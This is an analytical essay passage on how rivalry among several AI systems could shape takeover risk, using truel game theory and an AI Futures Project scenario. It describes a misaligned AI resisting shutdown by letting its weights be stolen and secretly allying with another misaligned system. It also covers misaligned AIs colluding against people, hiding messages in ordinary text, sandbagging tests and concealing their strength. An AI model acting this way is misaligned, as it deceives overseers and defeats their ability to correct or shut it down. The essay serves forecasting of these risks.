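If AI systems pursued their own goals, they could choose allies too. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, three American developers are about a month apart, and a Chinese developer starts more than six months behind.

The leading company's best system, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with those of the people it is meant to serve. It expects them to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy and secretly allies with China's leading system, which is also misaligned. The two trailing American companies merge around a system called Elara-3. After tests suggest that Agent-4 is probably misaligned, the US government orders its shutdown, but copies survive abroad. More than a dozen governments that don't trust the United States agree to run them.

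Agent-4 loses its position because the government thinks it is dangerous, not because rivals gang up on the strongest agent. But the government can shut Agent-4 down and use Elara-3 instead, whereas a country with only one leading developer would give up far more by shutting down its best system. Near-equal rivals can therefore endanger a leader by making it replaceable, even if they never attack it.

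By the end of the scenario, Elara-3 has most of America's AI computing power and faces an alliance of Agent-4 and the Chinese system. The two allies estimate their chance of taking over the world at 10%, and they expect to fall further behind. So they offer a deal, and the three systems agree to divide outer space. The Chinese system gets half, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 a quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. The three also design a new AI to enforce the agreement. Elara-3 tells the White House, but most people never hear about the deal.

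The weaker side thus gets three-quarters of the prize with about a tenth of the chance of winning a war. If Elara-3 cared only about its average share, it would hold out for 90% of the prize, minus the damage it would suffer in a war. It would then accept 25% only if that damage equalled at least 65% of the prize. The scenario instead makes Elara-3 cautious, because it wants to prevent deaths and prefers a certain quarter to a gamble on the whole, while its opponents are much more willing to gamble. A capability ranking doesn't measure these preferences or the damage a war would do.

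The scenario is a story that a few forecasters found plausible, so we can't use it to estimate how likely such a bargain is. Its main author thought the deal could just as well have collapsed into a world war, and chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to work out. Kokotajlo found the pace a bit too fast and the ending a bit too optimistic, and thought the United States might have kept racing and won.

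### Would several AIs be safer than one?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be safer with several superintelligent AIs than with one. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning it shares human values. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned. The rest might still want people as partners, much as small states can have influence within an alliance.

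Having many AIs is important to this argument. With four, the chance that at least one is aligned is 34%, but the chance that at least one is misaligned is over 99.9%. People might then depend on one aligned AI to hold off three misaligned ones. Developers also train their systems in similar ways, so all four could easily be misaligned for the same reason, in which case having four would be little better than having one.

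Misaligned AIs might also side with one another against people, even if their goals conflicted. They could negotiate much faster than people can, and might hide messages in ordinary-looking text. If they reasoned in similar ways, each could predict what the others would do. They might also inspect one another's code, or jointly build a new AI that pursued a mixture of their goals and hand their power to it. People would rarely have a say in these deals, so the deals would tend to ignore human interests. Rival colonial powers often behaved this way, negotiating with each other far more than with the people whose land they were dividing.

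The two sides disagree mainly about whether AIs could make binding promises. In the coalition model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, promises don't bind, and that can protect the weak. Suppose two AIs have powers of 5.9 and 5, and people have a power of 1. The weaker AI won't help to eliminate people, because the stronger one would then have more than half of the remaining power and could eliminate the weaker AI too. All three survive, but if the stronger AI's power rises to 6.1, it has more than half of the total and rules alone. People are safe only while their own power is greater than the gap between the two AIs.

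If the two AIs jointly built a successor and both trusted it to share the gains, people would lose even that protection, because the weaker AI would no longer need them to keep the stronger one in check. We can't tell from experiments with current models whether this could happen. Copies of one model coordinated well in two-player games but much less well in larger groups, and models formed factions around company labels. These results make an alliance among closely related AIs more plausible than one that unites all AIs against people.

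To assess this danger, forecasters should look for copies of the same model running in rival companies or countries, and for new ways for AIs to verify one another's promises. The leading model's score matters less here than whether the second- and third-ranked models could join forces.

### Humanity as the weakest player

While all three players in a truel are alive, nobody aims at the weakest. This is weak reassurance for people in a world with several far more capable AIs, because the comparison has several problems.

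People would not start out as the weakest side. They own the data centres, control the electricity supply and can shut systems down, as the US government does to Agent-4. A misaligned AI might then see people as its most dangerous opponent and, if it followed the strongest-opponent strategy, target them. Unlike a duelist, who gains nothing from a victim's gun, an AI that seized people's data centres could also use them to become stronger.

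Even if the AIs ignore people and fight each other first, people would still have to face the winner. If the strongest AI has a marksmanship of 1, its rival 0.8 and people 0.01, the random-order formulas give people a 1.1% chance of surviving. If all three picked their targets at random, that chance would be about 0.55%, so being weak doubles people's chance of surviving but leaves it very small.

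People would do better if the final duel never happened. For about half a century, the Iroquois preserved much of their independence by playing Britain and France against each other. They lost most of that leverage when France gave up Canada in 1763. A balance between AIs might similarly protect people while it lasted. The other hope is that an aligned AI wins, but then people would be safe because a powerful AI protected them, not because they were weak.

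The stronger parties might also make peace at the weakest party's expense, as Prussia, Russia and Austria did when they divided Poland. A loyal representative who takes part in such a deal protects the people it represents. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, people keep the Earth and a quarter of space because Elara-3 bargains for them. China's government has relied on a misaligned system, which bargains only for itself, and Elara-3 later helps to overthrow that government.

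In a truel, a missed shot harms nobody, but attacks in a real conflict can harm bystanders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AIs. Suppose each attack by one AI on another has a 2% chance of wiping people out by accident. Humanity would then have an even chance of surviving 34 attacks and a 10% chance of surviving 114, the same chance it has with the single AI in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example. They accept that frequent conflict could make one AI the safer option, but on balance they prefer several.

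Keeping the peace can also do harm. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, governments enforce the treaty by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months, which badly damages the economy.

The second-ranked AI may matter as much as the first for people's survival, because a strong runner-up can prevent the first from winning outright. Forecasters should also track how much of the electricity supply, chip production and weaponry people could still control without help from AI. If that share becomes very small, a balance between the AIs no longer depends on people.

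### Why the strongest might hide

When being the strongest attracts attacks, it pays to look weaker. Take player X from the earlier truel, whose rivals have marksmanship of 0.8 and 0.5. The table shows how X does if the rivals know its true accuracy, and how it does if they believe it is the weakest until only two players remain:

| X's marksmanship | Survives if rivals know it | Survives if rivals think X is the weakest |
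|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 28% | 45% |
| 0.79 | 38% | 57% |
| 0.81 | 24% | 57% |
| 1.00 | 29% | 63% |

If X has perfect accuracy, hiding it more than doubles X's chance of surviving. Hiding it also removes the penalty for overtaking a rival, so X can keep improving safely. These results assume that X can keep shooting without revealing its accuracy. A country that has to build enormous data centres would find it harder to hide its strength than a player in this game does.

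AI Frontiers points out that a state trying to avoid sabotage would have good reason to spread false information understating its progress. AI systems might also deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In both cases, a public ranking would place the most dangerous party too low.

Companies that sell AI have the opposite incentive, because high scores attract customers and investors. As long as the contest is mainly commercial, rankings should remain a fair guide to the models on sale. They would become less reliable if governments took over the leading projects, or if companies came to fear attack more than they valued publicity.

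Epoch AI's index understated Anthropic's lead in June 2026 because Anthropic had a more powerful model, Mythos 5, than the one that ranked first. But Anthropic had not kept Mythos 5 secret. DeepSeek also published R1 openly, so the surprise it caused shows that outsiders can easily miss progress even when developers don't hide it. There seems to be no documented case of a developer understating its AI to avoid an attack. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since successful concealment would leave no public record.

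Secrecy can leave other traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A forecaster could look for similar signs in AI. If a developer keeps buying chips and electricity while its researchers publish less and its public scores stop improving, it may be stronger than its rank suggests. But it may instead be struggling, or using the chips and electricity to run a large cloud business.
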